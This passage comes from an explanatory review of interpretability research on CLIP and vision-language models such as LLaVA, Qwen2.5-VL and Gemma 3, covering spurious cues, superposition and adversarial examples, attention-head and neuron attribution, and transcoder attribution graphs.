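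The study also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. These handled ambiguous names and written words better than text prompts did, but spurious cues misled them more. Labelled examples teach a classifier whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, but also which backgrounds are common in the dataset. The comparison is somewhat biased, because most of the misleading images were chosen for having fooled text prompts, and 50 of the spurious cues were already known artefacts of ImageNet.

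With SemanticLens, an auditor can look for components that influence a model's output but match nothing on a list of expected concepts. The method labels each component by comparing its most activating images with the list, and measures its influence on the output. *From What to How* applies this to CLIP's latents, using strong activation as a rough substitute for influence. Latents for clip art, video game graphics, watermarks and car logos were among those that matched no ImageNet class well. Such a component isn't necessarily a fault, so a person still has to decide whether the model should be using it. Most of the latents were hard to interpret because their top images had little in common, though strongly active latents tended to be clearer.

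### Red tint in melanoma images

The case study in *From What to How* uses the same kind of skin-lesion model that Hufe and colleagues attacked with text. It trains a linear classifier on the model's image vectors to separate melanomas from other lesions. Two of the latents that contribute most to the answer "not melanoma" represent red or pink tints in the background.

To test whether the classifier relied on this cue, they increased the red in the images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had become more likely to classify any lesion as harmless, and missing a melanoma is more dangerous than flagging a harmless lesion.

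For the repair, they calculated the average difference between the image vectors of strongly red and weakly red non-melanoma images, u, and trained a new classifier on altered vectors:

x′ = x + α (p − 0.5) u

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the change. Because redness now varied at random in training, it was a less useful cue. After this training, adding red to the images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

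The test changes the colour of the whole image, including the lesion, where redness can be a real sign of melanoma. In the new classifier, the main red latent counted slightly towards melanoma. The researchers consider this valid if the latent responds to the lesion itself, but the experiment doesn't separate redness in the lesion from redness around it.

### Superposition and adversarial weakness

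A classifier can learn to rely on visible cues such as backgrounds, written words and red tints because they are useful in its training data. Pixel attacks are harder to explain, because a change too small for people to notice can change the classifier's label. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features must let some of their directions overlap. CLIP ViT-B/32 does this whenever it compares an image with the thousand ImageNet class names in its 512-dimensional joint space. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others:

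reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features other than j. This extra part, called interference, is usually small because most features are inactive on any given input.

An attacker can greatly change a feature's reading by making small changes to many features that overlap with it. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, and the attacker changes each of their activations by 0.1. Each change moves the reading by only 0.005, but the total is 0.5 if the attacker chooses the signs so that all the changes push the same way. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel and give a total of about 0.05. This would explain why networks tolerate random noise but not a carefully chosen change of the same size.

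*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea in small artificial networks and found that vulnerability to adversarial examples closely followed the number of features per dimension. Its claims about real networks were tentative, since adversarial examples there could have other explanations.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studied toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of features took opposite directions. Adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked inputs, reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

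The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody has a way to change superposition in them without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately with the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

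### Why attacks transfer between models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. To raise class k over class j as much as possible with a change of a given size, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to

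⟨vᵢ, vₖ − vⱼ⟩

where vᵢ is the direction of the class that the evidence supports. This uses the fact that the trained networks read and write each class along nearly the same direction.

Suppose "dog" is the vector (1, 0), "cat" is (0, 1) and "fox" is (0.6, 0.8). A unit of evidence for "fox" adds 0.6 to the "dog" score and 0.8 to the "cat" score, so it moves the comparison by 0.2 towards "cat". If "fox" had its own dimension, at right angles to the other two, evidence for it would not affect the comparison.

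The attacks found by a standard gradient method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should find it with or without superposition. The prediction specific to superposition is that the attack will include evidence for unrelated classes.

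Stevinson and colleagues found that as the arrangement of features became more alike across models, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data influence this arrangement, so networks trained on similar data could share weaknesses even if neither was copied from the other. They also report the predicted patterns in vision transformers trained on small image datasets, mostly with an added bottleneck before the classifier. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial weakness but isn't necessary for it.

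### The rival account

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that are useful for classification but fragile. In their best-known experiment, they slightly altered the pixels of images until a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered images, using the wrong classes as labels. Every image in this training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary images with useful accuracy, so the small changes must contain patterns that distinguish cats from dogs.

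This is hard to explain if the attacks are only accidents of one network's geometry. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack activates an interfering combination of useful features, and that a new network can learn from those features. Their explanation could be right, but their experiments don't test it.

Both accounts can be true, since the data may contain fragile patterns that a network short of dimensions represents in overlapping directions. A network with more dimensions, trained on the same data, should stay vulnerable if fragile patterns are the main cause, but should become less vulnerable if interference is, provided it uses the extra dimensions to separate its features instead of adding more.

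## Do these methods carry over to vision-language models that generate text?

CLIP gives each image a single vector, and its classifiers compare that vector with the vectors for class names. LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 connect an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Their heads and neurons still add vectors to a residual stream, so the same kinds of measurement are possible. But the output is text, and the image information passes through many more layers before it affects that output.

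### From an image vector to a next-token score

Gemma-3-4b-it, the model that Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, study, divides an image into 4,096 patches. Its SigLIP encoder processes these and condenses them into 256 image tokens. The image tokens then pass through the 34 layers of the language model together with the tokens of the prompt. To choose the next token, the language model scores every token v in its vocabulary:

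score(v) = ⟨final vector at the last position, u_v⟩

Here u_v is the row for v in the unembedding matrix, which converts internal vectors into scores. The last position therefore has the same role as CLIP's class token. Image information affects the next word only if attention heads move it to the last position, directly or through other tokens.

In a vision-language model that generates text, the vector w that a neuron writes does not correspond to a direction in a joint text-image space. Researchers can still compute ⟨w, u_v⟩ to see which tokens the neuron directly promotes, but this is the logit lens, which is limited to a fixed vocabulary and is unreliable in early layers.

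There are also far more indirect routes. A neuron with 17 layers above it has 34 blocks between it and the output, which gives about 17 billion routes. Only 17 of these pass through one attention block and nothing else, compared with three of 64 for a layer 8 neuron in ViT-B/32. A neuron in the image encoder is even further from the output, because its signal has to cross the whole language model. Recent studies have mostly taken the encoder's output as given and attributed answers to parts of the language model.

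### Which heads bring image information to the answer

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked a head by replacing the keys and values it reads from the image with averages over 100 images. Blocking one head at a time had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the photographs, no head accounted for more than 5% of what the image contributed to the answer's score.

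Other heads might compensate for a blocked one, so Kim and colleagues adapted the random-subset method of Shah, Ilyas and Madry. For each photograph, they blocked a random 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs and fitted the method's linear model to the results. These fits explained, on average, more than 77% of the variance in held-out runs for every vision-language model.

To check the resulting weights, the researchers blocked every head and then restored them one by one, starting with the most important. This order recovered 80% of the score with fewer heads than ordering them by single ablations, by attention to the image, or at random. When the researchers instead removed heads in the same order, lowering the score below 20% took many more heads than recovering 80% of it, which showed that the models have spare capacity. The difference in the number of heads grew with model size.

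A head's importance had no significant correlation with how strongly it attended to the image. Attention determines only how much of a token's content a head moves, not whether that content supports the answer. For example, a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on a patch and writes 0.1 units of "dog" per unit of attention contributes 0.09 units, while a head that puts a weight of 0.2 on the patch and writes 3 units per unit of attention contributes 0.6. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but hardly affected the answer.

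Attention better indicated which image tokens mattered, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But for this comparison Kim and colleagues used only the heads they had already found important, weighted by importance.

Kim and colleagues also tested which text tokens receive the image information. It went mainly to the marker that opens the model's reply, including the last token before the answer, while the words of the question received almost none. When only the important tokens in that marker could receive it, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the score. They infer that the meaning of the question reaches the reply marker first, and that attention heads then fetch the image information relevant to the question.

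The weights were similar across ten wordings of the prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91, and the model relied on similar heads for photographs of related objects. However, these results come from one simple task, and each photograph took about 0.8 GPU hours.

### Do heads specialize in kinds of reasoning?

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads with particular roles in longer chains of reasoning. GPT-4.1 split visual questions into smaller steps, and people checked the results. This left 5,744 subquestions, each assigned to one of eight functions, such as recognizing objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

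For each head and function, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize from the head's output whether a subquestion involved that function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads had classifier accuracy above 90%. A successful classifier shows that the information is present in a head, but not that the model uses it. The classifiers also received the average output of the head's layer, so some of their accuracy may come from other heads.

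The interventions are therefore more informative. Jiang and colleagues took the top 10% of heads for each function and multiplied their outputs by 0.001. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this lowered accuracy on arithmetic subquestions to zero, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 65.9%.

The next table shows percent accuracy before and after suppression on 200 questions from each of two question-answering benchmarks. The researchers suppressed object-recognition heads for OK-VQA and arithmetic heads for Clevr-Math.

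| Model | OK-VQA | Clevr-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Smaller Gemma model | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Larger Gemma model | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Jiang and colleagues report a significant drop in all models, but only four of the twelve results fell by more than three points, and three rose. The Gemma models were already so inaccurate on Clevr-Math that their scores could not fall much further. The evidence for specialized heads is strong in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but inconsistent in the other models.

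Even in that model, the size of the effect depended on the replacement value. In a separate comparison, suppressing the arithmetic heads left 2.4% of answers correct, while replacing their outputs with averages from another function left 37.2% correct. For heads involved in recalling facts without the image, suppression had the smaller effect, leaving 57.1% of answers correct compared with 10.0% after replacement.

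### From heads to neurons

Earlier studies of neurons in multimodal models often ranked them by activation statistics, for example to find neurons specific to images or to a subject area. Others measured a neuron's importance by its effect on the output. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) place the 2024 work by Fang and colleagues on neuron attribution in multimodal language models in this second group. They criticize most existing methods for scoring neurons separately, without considering which attention heads supply the information for the task.

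Their method, HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation & Steering), starts with the heads:

1. Replace each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measure how much task performance falls. Keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
2. For each neuron, calculate its direct contribution to the correct answer y at the last input token, c = z⟨w, u_y⟩. Here z is the neuron's activation, and u_y is the average of the unembedding vectors of the answer's tokens, scaled to length 1. For captions, rare tokens count for more in the average.
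3. Replace each important head h again, recompute the later layers, and calculate the neuron's new contribution, c_h.
4. Score the neuron by how much its contribution falls, averaged over examples and weighted by the importance of each head:

score = Σ_h α_h · average of max(0, c − c_h)

The weights α_h add up to 1. The method then selects the 1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is several thousand in models of this size.

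Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the answer's score. Replacing head A lowers this contribution to 0.5, a drop of 1.5. Replacing head B raises it to 2.2, which counts as a drop of 0. If the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the neuron scores 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.125. Another neuron that adds 5.0 whichever head is replaced scores zero.

HONES and the second-order method therefore find different neurons. The second-order method follows a signal from a neuron through a later head to the output, while HONES follows a signal from a head through a later neuron. Replacing a head can't change the activation of a neuron in an earlier layer, so HONES gives a neuron no credit for supplying a head with information. HONES also measures contributions only at the last token, so it leaves out everything neurons do on image tokens. Wang and colleagues say they aim to trace back to the neurons that provide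 information along these pathways, but their formula selects neurons that respond to the heads' output.

### Masking and steering the selected neurons

Wang and colleagues used 12,000 COCO photographs for four tasks: answering questions, transcribing a marked piece of text, writing captions, and matching images with captions. They selected neurons on 7,000 of the photographs and tested them on 3,000 others. This table shows the average relative loss of performance across the tasks after masking 1% of neurons.

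| Neurons masked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| HONES without heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The versions with random heads or no heads are the most useful controls, because they show that choosing the right heads accounts for much of the effect. The comparison with average activation is less fair, since HONES uses the correct answers and activation statistics don't. On question answering, Wang and colleagues also tested other methods that use the answers. Masking the HONES neurons lowered performance by 27.3% in LLaVA and 36.5% in Qwen, compared with 20.8% and 24.5% for neurons chosen by a gradient-based method. Masking the neurons ranked highest by direct contribution alone lowered it by only 7.4% and 9.8%.

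Some of the published figures look wrong. The transcription results for all three activation-based baselines are identical in LLaVA and Qwen to two decimal places. HONES also has the largest effect on the other three tasks, so its lead doesn't depend on the transcription results. The problem is more serious in the test on new datasets, where the highest loss for each of the four tasks exactly matches the Qwen result for that task on the original photographs. Until someone corrects or explains this, that test is poor evidence that the findings generalize.

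Most of the selected neurons were important for only one task, but smaller groups shared between tasks often mattered more. In Qwen, masking the neurons shared by question answering and caption matching lowered question-answering performance by 26.0%. Masking those specific to question answering lowered it by 14.8%, and masking a random group as large as the shared one lowered it by 1.3%.

For captioning, masking the neurons shared with both question answering and transcription at first did the most damage. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were using words visible in the photographs, so they covered those words. In LLaVA, the loss from masking this group then fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the loss from masking neurons shared only with question answering rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. Qwen showed the same reversal. The result links a group of neurons to a specific kind of image content,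 which a ranking alone can't do.

Finally, the researchers tried to improve performance by multiplying the activation of each neuron in a task's most important shared group by a learned factor. They kept the original weights fixed and penalized large changes in the models' predictions. The average of the four task scores rose from 57.2 to 59.5 in LLaVA and from 62.6 to 64.0 in Qwen. Learning factors for random neurons brought no improvement. Using the best single factor for the whole group gave averages of 58.7 and 63.1, so learning a separate factor for each neuron added less than a point.

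The same factors improved results on other datasets by less than one point without further training. The localization experiments gave similar results in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, but Wang and colleagues did not test much larger models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Attribution graphs

HONES ranks neurons but doesn't show how they work together. An attribution graph connects the input to the output through a chain of intermediate units. Yang and colleagues built such graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, replacing the language model's MLP blocks with transcoders.

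A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Yang and colleagues gave each layer about 164,000 latents and kept only the 48 strongest on each token. A separate error node holds whatever the transcoder fails to predict.

The graph describes one prompt. It holds attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values, and treats the set of active latents as fixed. The model is then linear around that prompt. The strength of the connection from latent s to a later latent t is

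A(s → t) = a_s · ⟨e_t, J d_s⟩

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction it writes (its decoder vector), and e_t is the direction that t reads (its encoder vector). The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a signal from one to the other.

Suppose s has an activation of 2, and J turns its decoder vector into (0.5, 0.3). If t's encoder vector is (0.8, 1), the connection has a strength of 2 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1) = 1.4. The strengths of all the connections into t add up to its input before the ReLU, provided the sum includes the error nodes and constants.

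### The second-order effect as a single pass through attention

Other latents have their own nodes in the graph, so J covers only routes that pass through no MLP block. With two attention layers between s and t, and H₁ and H₂ for what their heads do at the frozen weights,

J = (I + H₂)(I + H₁) = I + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The term I is the direct route through the residual stream. H₁ and H₂ are each a route through one attention layer, and H₂H₁ is the route through both.

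The second-order effect in CLIP consists of the middle terms, H₁ + H₂. We can calculate it by replacing the latent's decoder vector with the neuron's w and the latent's activation with the neuron's, then reading the result at the class token through the projection matrix P. An edge in an attribution graph also includes H₂H₁, which the second-order formula leaves out.

Attribution graphs also cover routes through MLP blocks by linking one edge to the next. For example, a latent for fur might activate a latent for dogs, which then promotes the token "dog". This is a major advantage in a deep language model, where single-pass routes are a tiny minority. However, the graph depends on transcoders that only approximate the original blocks, whereas the second-order calculation uses CLIP's own neurons.

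### What the graphs of Gemma contain

Yang and colleagues had people inspect the latents, group those with similar roles, and add up the connections between groups. For a picture of Mars, the resulting circuit runs from visual latents for planets to a latent that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. It also contains latents for space shuttles, although the picture doesn't show one. Latents that combine visual and verbal concepts mostly appeared from around layer 20 onward.

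The researchers tested the circuit by suppressing the visual Mars latents in the middle layers and switching on Earth latents from another graph. Later latents and the final answer changed to Earth. This shows that the chosen latents can control the answer. However, the experiment used the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and the researchers judged the results by inspection. The experiment doesn't establish that the original Gemma would respond the same way or that the connection strengths are accurate.

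In another case, Gemma answered that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph connected the image to the answer "5" through latents for hands and the number five, and the researchers found no latent for six. Gemma may therefore have relied on an association between hands and five instead of counting. But the researchers could not tell whether the encoder failed to represent the extra finger or the language model failed to use that information.

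Each graph took about 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and collecting examples to interpret roughly 1,000 latents took another 20 GPU hours. Yang and colleagues could present only a handful of cases, with no overall measure of accuracy, because each prompt required so much manual work.

### Grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders on the same model and compared them with SAEs. They scored each image patch by how much its latents supported a word in the caption:

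patch score = Σ (latent activation) · ⟨decoder vector, gradient of the word's score⟩

The sum covers the patch's latents in all layers. The researchers then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability. In the published examples, the patches chosen with transcoders showed the relevant object more clearly, and removing them lowered the probability more.

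The formula gives little reason to expect this difference. The SAEs and the transcoders both reconstruct the output of the same MLP blocks, and both leave about 5% of its variance unexplained. If the patch score is a plain sum, then in both cases it is the dot product of nearly the same reconstructed vector with the same gradient, so only constants and reconstruction errors could make the scores differ. An average over many captions would help settle this, but Damianos and colleagues report only individual examples.

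As a control, they paired photographs with questions that don't depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the ten highest-scoring patches then had almost no effect. But removing any ten patches should have little effect if the model doesn't use the photograph, so this result is little evidence of the scores' quality. The traced circuits are better evidence because they contained almost no connections from the image to the answer.

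The researchers also tested whether the shape of a circuit could reveal hallucinations, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. They used 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, labelled with the help of GPT-5, and described each circuit by five numbers. Circuits for hallucinated answers had slightly shorter connections between tokens (64.5 positions on average, compared with 69.6 for correct answers), and their activity was slightly more concentrated in a few latents.

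A classifier using the five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a random baseline. This is a modest signal from a small sample. Damianos and colleagues did not compare the classifier with simpler indicators, such as the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

### What frozen attention hides

In these systems, attention both selects the image information relevant to the question and carries it to the answer. Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a blue house, and the question is "What colour is the car?" The word "car" makes a late head attend to the car's patches, and the head carries "red" to the last token. An attribution graph with frozen attention connects the "red" latent on those patches to the answer. It shows no such connection for the word "car", even though changing it to "house" would change the answer to "blue". The graph therefore omits how the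 question led the model to answer "red" rather than "blue".

The findings on reply markers suggest that this omission matters in practice. If the question's meaning reaches those tokens first and then affects which image information the heads copy, part of the question's influence passes through attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed. The second-order formula also treats attention weights as fixed in CLIP, but CLIP's image encoder never receives a question.

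Experiments that recompute attention can include this influence. Kim and colleagues replace a head's image keys as well as its values, which changes its attention. HONES replaces a head and then recomputes the later layers. Neither method shows which earlier neuron or latent caused a head to attend to a particular patch.

An experimenter could measure the missing part by removing a latent for "car" from the question in two runs, one with attention weights fixed at their recorded values and one with attention free to change. The difference between the two answer scores would show how much of the latent's effect comes from changes in attention. The run with fixed weights would also test the graph, because any disagreement with its prediction would have to come from normalization, latents switching on or off, or the transcoders' errors.
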